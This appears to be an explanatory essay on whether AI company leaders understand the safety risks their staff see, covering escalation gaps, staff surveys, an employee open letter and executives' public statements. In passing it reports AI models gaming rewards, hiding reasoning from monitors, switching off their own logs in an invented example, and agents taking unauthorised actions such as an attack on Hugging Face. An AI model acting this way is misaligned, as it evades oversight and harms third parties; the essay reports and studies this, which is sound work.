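# Do AI company leaders understand the risks their own staff see?

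## What it would mean for leaders to understand a risk

In the autumn of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies gave accounts of their own executives that are hard to reconcile. In September, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In November, employees told Axios that executives had become out of touch with the severity of safety risks, as Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (2026).

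Both can be true. Explaining how requires some background on who does what in these companies, and then a precise account of what an executive might fail to understand.

### Who builds, who tests, who decides

AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and code. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it works by trial and error and receives a reward for passing tests. Mills noted that as models improve, they also get better at gaming those rewards. Marks pointed out in the September thread that developers cannot "program" a model to behave as they would like. A company therefore learns what its model is like largely by testing it and watching it work. Knowledge of a danger starts with whoever ran the test or read the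 logs, because there is no design document from which a chief executive could learn of it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company runs the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, its employees use the model while the company monitors what it does. External deployment is release to customers. An internal model is one that the company has trained and may use every day but has not yet released to customers.

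Safety staff do the testing. These are employees whose main job is to test models for danger, make them behave as intended, or secure them. Anthropic has a *Frontier Red Team* that stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. Every leading lab also has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's best-known testing group is the Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it the month before. OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), so an outsider may have trouble establishing even who does the testing.

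What they test for depends on the company's safety framework, a written policy that sets out which dangerous abilities to look for, what protections each level of ability requires, and who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of people; and loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The framework lets the company decide whether to bring in outside evaluators.

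Testers generally advise leaders, who make the decisions. Leaders here means the chief executive and the executives who rule on training and release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation. The company has proposed a stricter process for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and each would hold a veto, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A head of safety with a veto has much more power than one whose advice the chief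 executive may decline. OpenAI presented these proposals as early guidelines and expected to revise them.

A company's leaders answer to its board of directors, which typically appoints the chief executive, can dismiss that person, and oversees the largest decisions. The board does not run tests, and most of what it knows about a model comes from management. At OpenAI, a board committee called the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety decisions. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects part of the company's board. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 description of the trust, explains that the arrangements are meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 requires both the board and the trust to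 approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

### Why staff may know months earlier

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI told the public in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the top level of danger on the company's cybersecurity scale. On August 28, it began training a significantly more powerful successor, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026). A few days later, the company concluded that Astra had reached the top level. Some employees were already working on the next model when outsiders were discussing Astra.

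The lag can be longer when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that limited internal use of an unreleased model had exposed failures the company's tests had missed, and that the company had paused access. The public had known for about two months that the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Axios noted that American federal regulation is light and that companies mostly decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour, although California law now requires some serious incidents to be reported.

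Some dangers also arise before release. A misaligned model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. In version 3.4 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects the most serious form of this problem to apply in the near term mostly to models that AI companies use heavily themselves. Without customers seeing it, such a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence that people use to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly has a section on the review a model goes through before internal deployment.

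"Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else", Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory body shortly after OpenAI dismissed them. They believe the dismissals have discouraged open discussion of safety. OpenAI denies punishing them for speaking out and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three are probably right that safety staff usually see risks first, but leaders may know more of the context. A tester who knows one model's failures in detail may know little about what another team found, what safeguards the company plans to add, or what government officials have told the chief executive.

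### The general risk and the specific finding

Knowing that AI might cause a catastrophe is different from knowing what a particular model did in a particular test. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That is an estimate of the general risk, and a person can reach such a view from published work and argument without reading a test log.

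Astra's cybersecurity rating is a specific finding. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that, given suitable tools and access, the model can break into many well-defended systems without human direction, using previously unknown flaws. Unlike an opinion about extinction, a finding like this can trigger obligations. The *Preparedness Framework* calls this level Critical and requires safeguards during development, regardless of the company's release plans.

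Whether a leader "understands the risk" depends on which risk is meant, because a leader can be well informed about one and ignorant of another. A founder who has worried about extinction for fifteen years may not know that a test failed last Tuesday. Another executive may read every test report but dismiss extinction as science fiction.

A risk estimate also needs to specify the size of the disaster. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" for existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. If an engineer rates the danger high by the first standard and an executive rates it low by the second, they may not disagree.

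Being informed also has to include hearing the doubts that the people who ran a test have about its result. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may draw out more. It decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by making what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If the testers had only three days and think they missed things, an executive who hears only that the model is "below the threshold" has not been told the full finding.

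This means the two claims from autumn 2026 conflict much less than they appear to. Marks was writing about the general risk. The Axios report's phrase, "the severity of safety risks", could refer to the general risk or to what particular unreleased models have done. The executive most worried about AI could also be the one who knows least about the model now in testing.

### Three gaps and a reverse case

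A gap in awareness exists when staff know of a specific finding and nobody has told the leaders. To take an invented case:

A tester sees a model switch off its own activity log in four of fifty runs, but the summary that reaches the chief executive reads "no blocking issues".

When a leader is unaware of a risk that staff see, escalation has failed, meaning that the finding or worry did not reach someone with the power to act on it. The tester may have kept quiet, a manager may have shortened the report until the warning was lost, or the chief executive may have made it known that bad news was unwelcome. An executive who did that is still unaware of the risk, but a regulator would be right to judge the case more harshly.

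With a gap in belief, the information has arrived and leaders judge it differently from staff.

The chief executive and the tester have both read the full log, but the chief executive concludes that a badly built test confused the model, while the tester thinks the model was hiding something.

NASA's managers and engineers were similarly far apart on the odds of losing a Space Shuttle. Such a gap does not by itself show who is right. Testers look at failures all day, which may make failure seem more typical than it is, while executives are mostly around people who want to ship. Staff also disagree among themselves. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills think the control problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models.

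A gap in action is what remains when leaders share the worried staff's judgement and still decide otherwise than those staff would.

> The chief executive agrees that the model was hiding something, but the release goes ahead on Monday because a competitor with weaker safeguards is about to launch.

Marks's explanation for why developers carry on was roughly that they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted the thread, drew a contrast between two employers. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff, in Nolan's account, understand the risks and are "locked in a race to get there first". That is close to a gap in belief at OpenAI and a gap in action at Anthropic, although Coxon was describing staff generally and not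 only leaders.

Anthropic defends continuing development in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by arguing that if one developer pauses while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research. The argument may be correct, but every company in the race can make it about the others. People who reason this way have plainly heard about the danger, and sending them more test reports would not change their reasoning. GovAI observed that Anthropic's public risk reports leave room for the company to call industry-wide risk unacceptably high and proceed anyway. If that happened, the public record would show a gap between the risk the company recognized and how it acted.

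Then there is the reverse case, in which leaders worry more than most of their staff.

A chief executive who has seen the plans for the next three models wants a six-month delay. Most of the engineers, who know only the current model, think the delay is pointless.

Marks's remark, if accurate, describes this pattern for the general risk. One plausible cause is that leaders see across teams and further ahead. Another is that some of them entered the field because they were afraid of AI, while a later hire may simply have wanted a good engineering job. But critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit the dominant companies, Axios reported. Public alarm is therefore weak evidence that leaders are more worried than their staff. Private alarm, or a decision that costs the company money, is much better evidence. Even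 a very worried leader can be unaware of a particular finding, or release the model anyway.

These situations can look identical from outside, because in each one a company releases a model that some of its own staff thought unsafe. But they need different remedies. A new hotline does not help when the chief executive read the report and disagreed with it. Any diagnosis has to start with whether leaders were aware of the risk, because nobody can tell disagreement from ignorance until both sides have the same information.

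| Situation | Evidence that would show it | Evidence against it | Remedy that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in awareness | A dated test result, and a later briefing for leaders that omits it | Messages or minutes in which leaders discuss the result before deciding | A duty to send such findings up with their caveats intact, and a deadline for a reply |
| Gap in belief | Leaders and staff read the same record and give different odds | Their estimates converge once both have the full record | An outside evaluator, or a further test whose meaning both sides agree on beforehand |
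| Gap in action | Leaders accept the staff's estimate, then overrule their advice | Leaders delay or cancel at real cost to the company | A veto, a regulator, or an agreement that also binds competitors |
| Reverse case | Leaders' private statements or costly decisions show more worry than a confidential staff survey | The alarm appears only in public, or the survey shows equal worry | Leaders show staff what worries them, and outsiders hold leaders to it |

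To judge a particular company, one first has to establish what its staff believe and what its leaders believe. The next step is to follow a test result along the official route to the chief executive, look for where it weakens, and check that route against two known failures at OpenAI. One then has to examine what the board hears, how staff can go past their managers, and whether leaders who know of a risk act on it.

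## Finding out what staff believe

No published survey measures what the whole staff of an AI company believe about the dangers of its work. People who write that "the staff are worried" rely on weaker evidence, such as a petition, a few employees who spoke under their own names, or a reporter's unnamed sources. Some of it is good, but all of it leaves out most of the workforce, who probably differ from the employees who spoke up.

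### What staff surveys have asked

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has come closest to surveying AI company staff. In its early research, most insiders at the leading developers did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. About half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. A tester who is unsure may well mention an odd result to a colleague and take it no further. People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions have presumably thought about whistleblowing more than their colleagues have, so the share of all staff who don't know about the policies may be even higher. These findings don't measure how dangerous employees think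 AI is.

In 2026, AIWI opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, and the questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate a concern, and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer. This protects respondents, but it also means that a director of one of the six companies will learn little about that company.

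In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey of "AI workers" by the marketing agency Movchan. In it, 82 percent said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. The headline was about safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy", so an employee who said nothing about a chatbot that misquoted prices would count. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked at a leading lab. The 82 percent therefore deserves little weight here, as does the 72 percent who said they would support a pause. The reasons for silence are more useful, because they would apply at the labs too. Of those surveyed, 42 percent feared an industry blacklist and 40 percent feared losing equity.

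Companies could collect better numbers themselves. Anthropic already surveys its staff about what its models can do, but no company has published a similar survey about how dangerous its staff think the models are.

### Why surveys of AI researchers cannot stand in

Lacking better data, writers often cite surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The surveys' best-known result is that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad.

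AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the 2023 survey that produced the number. The group wrote to everyone it could contact who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. Respondents gave a probability that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigned them different wordings of the question to check whether the wording affected their answers. The median answer was 10 percent for one wording and 5 percent for the others.

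AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that frightened people were keener to fill in its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the group paid people to take part, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so activists did not produce that figure. It is less clear what the 5 percent means, since someone who has barely considered a question may write "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but who knows". AI Impacts itself asks readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

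O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for a probability of catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own survey, run in the summer of 2024, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of researchers gave an answer about existential risk. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, and 11 percent named malicious use.

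The two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The newer survey also had a lower response rate. The reported figure is 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable responses came from 99,516 invitations, or about 4 percent.

Neither survey is a good guide to what lab staff believe. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Both surveys found people through their publications, which misses the many lab employees who publish nothing. Lab researchers also seem to think differently from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs and universities in August and September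 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Lab researchers may know something the academics do not, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to take jobs at labs.

### What the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" count

The largest collective statement by lab employees is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026. Signers asked the US government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted to be able to slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international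 coordination to pace automated research*, but they did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

An online copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. By August 2, the total was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In September, Nolan still put it at more than 1,300, so most people who were going to sign seem to have done so within a week.

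Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the petition, as did the company's co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

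So an employee who signed was not defying management. This matters when comparing the letter with an earlier one, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaint that their companies' confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Worry probably grew over the next two years, but the rise from 13 signers to 1,134 doesn't show by how much, because it is far easier to sign a letter that the chief scientist has signed. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 withheld their names, which suggests that nearly a quarter saw some risk in signing.

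#### From a count to a share

Calculating the share of staff who signed requires the headcount on the day, which fast-growing companies rarely publish. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had 4,000 employees in July. Its 533 signers would be 13 percent of the staff. With 2,500 employees, they would be 21 percent. The choice of denominator matters even more for Google, because one could use the staff of Google DeepMind or of the whole company, which is many times larger. The signers include a security officer at Google Cloud and an engineer at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division.

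The share of staff who signed a letter is a minimum estimate of support for it. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, but they may also have been on holiday, disliked petitions, feared a manager's reaction, or thought the request too weak to bother with. Nobody recorded how many disagreed, so if 13 percent of a company signed, actual support could be anywhere from 13 percent to nearly 100 percent.

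The number of signers also measures only the minimum support for one request, not belief in extinction. The 70 comments that signers left show this. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could comfortably sign this letter, and someone who puts it at one in two might refuse because they think tools for a future slowdown would come too late.

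Marks, who signed the letter, interpreted it more strongly, writing that many employees "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent. That may be true of the people Marks knows, but the text that all the signers endorsed makes a weaker claim.

### Employees who spoke under their own names

Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on September 7, and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first stage of a model's learning. That work involved building models rather than testing them for danger, so evidently safety staff are not the only ones alarmed.

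Giving up a job at Anthropic shortly before its stock market listing is good evidence of sincerity, but it is evidence about only one person. Counting resignations also leaves out everyone who stayed, including those who stayed because they were worried and thought they could do more good inside.

Coxon's most useful contribution is the comparison of the two workforces, since few people have worked at both companies. But Coxon worked at OpenAI first, so the comparison is between an earlier OpenAI and a later Anthropic, and OpenAI may have changed since Coxon left. The summer's incidents, in which both companies' models took unauthorised actions against real organisations, could have changed many minds.

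Two Anthropic employees backed Coxon publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10 percent and made the broader claim that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Nolan, Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The estimate is Hubinger's own, but "we" could mean a team, a circle of friends or most of the company.

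Marks, writing in a personal capacity, went further, saying that AI developers as a whole believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. This claim and the remark about seniority both came without figures. Marks leads a safety research team at Anthropic, and so is well placed to know what its researchers and their managers think, but is less likely to know the views of its sales staff, let alone Meta's engineers. Both statements are best read as an informed impression of Anthropic, or of part of it.

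People who can speak this freely are unusual. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who can challenge their executives openly because they are in very short supply. The most sought-after have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that wants to keep them has to tolerate a lot. An ordinary engineer has no such protection, and may have noticed that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), one of the three reported hearing that the company objected to too much talk with outside safety organisations.

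Some worried staff don't speak publicly because they are afraid to. Staff who think the risk is modest and the company is handling it often say nothing either, because they have little reason to post about it. Public statements therefore understate worry in one way and overstate it in another, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### What anonymous sources add

Anonymity helps staff who are afraid to speak. In November 2026, Mills reported in Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' internal models could be released safely. But readers cannot tell how many people Mills approached, how many declined, or whether the sources all know one another. Some of the sources were outside the companies. The report attributed the complaint that executives had become out of touch to "multiple" employees, without saying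 how many.

The report is good evidence that such views exist at the leading companies, though we can learn little from it about how common they are. The strongest reason to believe it is that its sources disagreed about whether to stop training new models and whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. A faction feeding a story to the press would probably have agreed on its demands.

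Neither company's reply, as Mills reported it, addressed whether executives were out of touch. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

Similar complaints predate the models in dispute. In 2024, the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. One person said a lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. Another feared that a lab could not contain a highly capable system, and others worried about cybersecurity. Gladstone did not name the individuals or their companies, so the accounts can't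 be used to judge any particular lab. The complaints may recur because the labs have had the same fault for years, or because a certain kind of employee always talks to investigators.

Anonymous accounts are most useful as leads. One of Mills's sources might be wrong about the mood of the company but right that an internal model hid its reasoning from monitors. A regulator can check the claim about the model by asking for the test records.

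### Where in a company the concern sits

Even an accurate company-wide average would hide a lot of variation among staff. Anthropic accounted for 47 percent of the first day's signatures, which fits both Coxon's account and the company's reputation as the lab where people worry most. Far fewer came from Google and Meta despite their size, but many of their employees don't work on training AI models and may never have heard of the letter.

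Differences between teams are probably large. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. But the groups were small, with roughly ten safety researchers, most of whom had come through a single fellowship, and about 18 people from industry. Experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field concludes that explaining the concepts better would help. Perhaps it would, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn the concepts and to apply for safety jobs.

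This is a problem for anyone who treats the views of safety staff as those of the whole staff. Safety staff see the most evidence, but they were also more worried than most people before they saw any of it. The letter does not show how much their colleagues' views differ, because a large share of the signers from Anthropic and OpenAI gave their job as "Member of Technical Staff", which does not reveal their team. A recruiter and several salespeople also signed.

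Nobody has published figures on how staff beliefs vary by rank. The complaints employees made to Mills conflict with Marks's impression and with the many executive signatures on the July letter, though those employees may not have meant the general risk.

### How concern can fall though nobody changes their mind

The date of hiring may matter as much as rank. An OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that the company had roughly doubled in size every year they had worked there. The employee said that many people who fear an AI catastrophe refuse to join, and that those who care a great deal often find the work stressful and leave. Most of the worried people who left, according to the employee, did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. The employee saw no need to assume the subject was taboo, since for most people a job is just a job, and large groups of recruits from Google or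 Amazon bring those companies' habits with them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, made a similar but sharper complaint, telling Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized".

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are seriously concerned. Over a year, 20 percent of the concerned employees and 10 percent of the others leave. The company then hires until it has 2,000 people, and 15 percent of the recruits are concerned.

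| Stage | Concerned | All staff | Share concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the year | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| After 60 concerned and 70 other employees leave | 240 | 870 | 28% |
| After 1,130 recruits join | about 410 | 2,000 | about 20% |

The share has dropped by a third, although no one has changed their mind. If the company doubles again at the same rates, the share will fall to about 17 percent.

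Departures caused little of the decline. If both groups had left at the same 10 percent rate, the share would still have fallen to about 22 percent. A critic who suspected a purge would therefore be mostly wrong. None of the decline came from staff being reassured, so an executive would be wrong to read it that way.

Meanwhile, the number of concerned employees rose from 300 to about 410. A petition at this company could gain signatures every year even as the share of employees who agreed with it fell.

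The example also suggests a mundane explanation for Marks's remark. At the end of the year, 28 percent of the longer-serving staff are concerned, compared with 15 percent of the recruits. If the longer-serving staff hold most of the senior jobs, concern will rise with seniority, even if nobody became more worried after a promotion or learned anything alarming in a senior meeting. Real rates of hiring and departure by level of concern are unknown for every lab. Anthropic's recruits may be more worried than those in the example, because its stance on safety attracts people.

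### A survey that would settle the matter

A board could answer most of these questions in a month. It would hire an outside organisation to survey every employee, in all departments, and have the results sent to the board and the chief executive at the same time. Executives would answer the same questions as everyone else:

1. What is the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity within ten years?
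2. Which of the following has our newest internal model done in testing? (The list mixes real findings with invented ones.)
3. Should we have delayed our last major release, and if so, for how long?
4. If you saw something dangerous tomorrow, whom would you tell? Have you ever done so, and did you get an answer?
5. What do you think the typical executive here would answer to the first question?

The second question tests for a gap in awareness, because it separates people who know what happened from people who only have an opinion. If executives and testers do equally well on it but differ on the first, the gap is in belief. If they agree on both but differ on the third, the gap is in action. The fifth shows whether staff who call their leaders complacent know what those leaders think. The real findings may be secret, so the outside organisation would need clearance to handle them, and employees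 not allowed to see them would need a version without the second question.

AI Impacts' methods are worth copying, especially randomly assigning question wordings and having test respondents think aloud about what each question means. The response rate matters even more. If 600 of 1,000 employees reply and 40 percent of them are concerned, the true share of concerned employees is between 24 percent, if none of the other 400 are concerned, and 64 percent, if all of them are. With 900 replies and the same 40 percent, the range narrows to between 36 and 46 percent. Employees should therefore be able to answer during working hours, and the organisers should report how many replied from each team.

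AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet to weed out impostors it plans to monitor metadata on how people complete its survey. A company can avoid this problem because it knows who its employees are. To keep the survey anonymous, the outside organisation can send each employee a single-use link and keep no record of who received which one. It should publish results by team, rank and year of hiring, but never for a group of fewer than about ten people, because colleagues could guess who said what.

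That rule is hard to apply to senior executives, because a company may have only six or eight who decide on training and release. Pooling their answers with those of executives at other labs would protect them, but the board would learn nothing about its own executives. It would be better for them to answer the board by name. A chief executive who wants to know what the staff really think needs anonymity much less than a junior engineer does.

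Finally, the company should repeat the survey every year and ask everyone who leaves the same questions. Otherwise, if fewer employees reported being worried, the board couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or worried employees had just become a smaller share of the staff.

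## Finding out what leaders believe

Leaders of AI companies have said a lot about the dangers of AI in interviews, Senate hearings, essays and, since October 2026, a share prospectus. They usually had something to gain, such as investment, recruits or a change in the law, so it helps to ask what the speaker risked if a statement was false.

### What a false statement would cost

Interviews are the weakest evidence of what leaders believe. If a chief executive tells a podcast host that the chance of disaster is 20 percent, nobody will ever be able to prove that the executive really thinks it is 2 percent, or 60. A signed statement is a little better, because opponents can quote it against the signer for years. But most signers had no say in the wording, and they often promise nothing.

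The most famous signed statement dates from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed it, according to a collection of leaders' statements by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The sentence contains no probability or date, and it predates the models that worry staff today.

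A leader who writes an essay asking for rules on their own company may risk more, because a legislator might act on the request. How much more depends on whether the rules would hurt that company or mainly its rivals.

Private messages are also valuable, because their writers did not expect the public to read them. Court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI include an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, months before they helped found the company. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. He was already reasoning about a race years before OpenAI had anything to sell. But he was also pitching to a rich man who was known to fear AI. A 2017 email is more convincing because it was risky to send. In it, two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and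 Greg Brockman, told Musk, the project's main funder, that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over a superhuman AI. All of these messages are old, though, and each side in a lawsuit picks the ones that help its case.

Before a company sells shares to the public, it publishes a prospectus, which must list the main risks to the business. In the United States, the chief executive and most of the directors must sign the filing, and investors can sue if it contains a material misstatement or leaves out something material. Shareholders sue over dangers that a company hid, but they have little reason to sue over one that it described and that never came about. A prospectus can therefore show that leaders know of a danger and dare not leave it out, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they think the danger is.

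### What the leaders have said

Amodei has been the most explicit. In 2025, he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). In January 2026, he described the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" in a 38-page essay that Axios saw before publication.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the rate at which models improve, and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet,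 a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei explained why he had changed his mind. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He now thinks models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would bind Anthropic and its competitors. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside each company, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and rejected the idea that building AI means rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Amodei wrote that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

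That is consistent with the 25 percent estimate, though it sounds far more hopeful. Someone can believe that the risk would be tiny if companies and governments were careful, and still put the chance of disaster at one in four because they often aren't. An interviewer who wants to know a leader's view should ask both what the leader expects to happen and what they think is achievable.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has been more specific about evidence but has given no probability. In *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026), Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Pachocki drew partly on OpenAI's own tests. The company relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki reported that this is becoming less dependable, because models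 can increasingly manipulate their own reasoning and have become much smarter even without writing it out. Based on internal results, Pachocki also expects that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

In the same essay, Pachocki explained that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The essay offers little evidence that OpenAI's leaders do not understand the risk, but more evidence that their actions fall short of their understanding.

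Altman's public tone has changed the most. In 2015, he said that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023, he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to license AI developers. By 2025, as the Future of Life Institute documents, he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" and writing that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". He sounded worried again in September 2026, when he told Axios that models were becoming "superhuman" in some abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (*AI models are becoming unknowable*).

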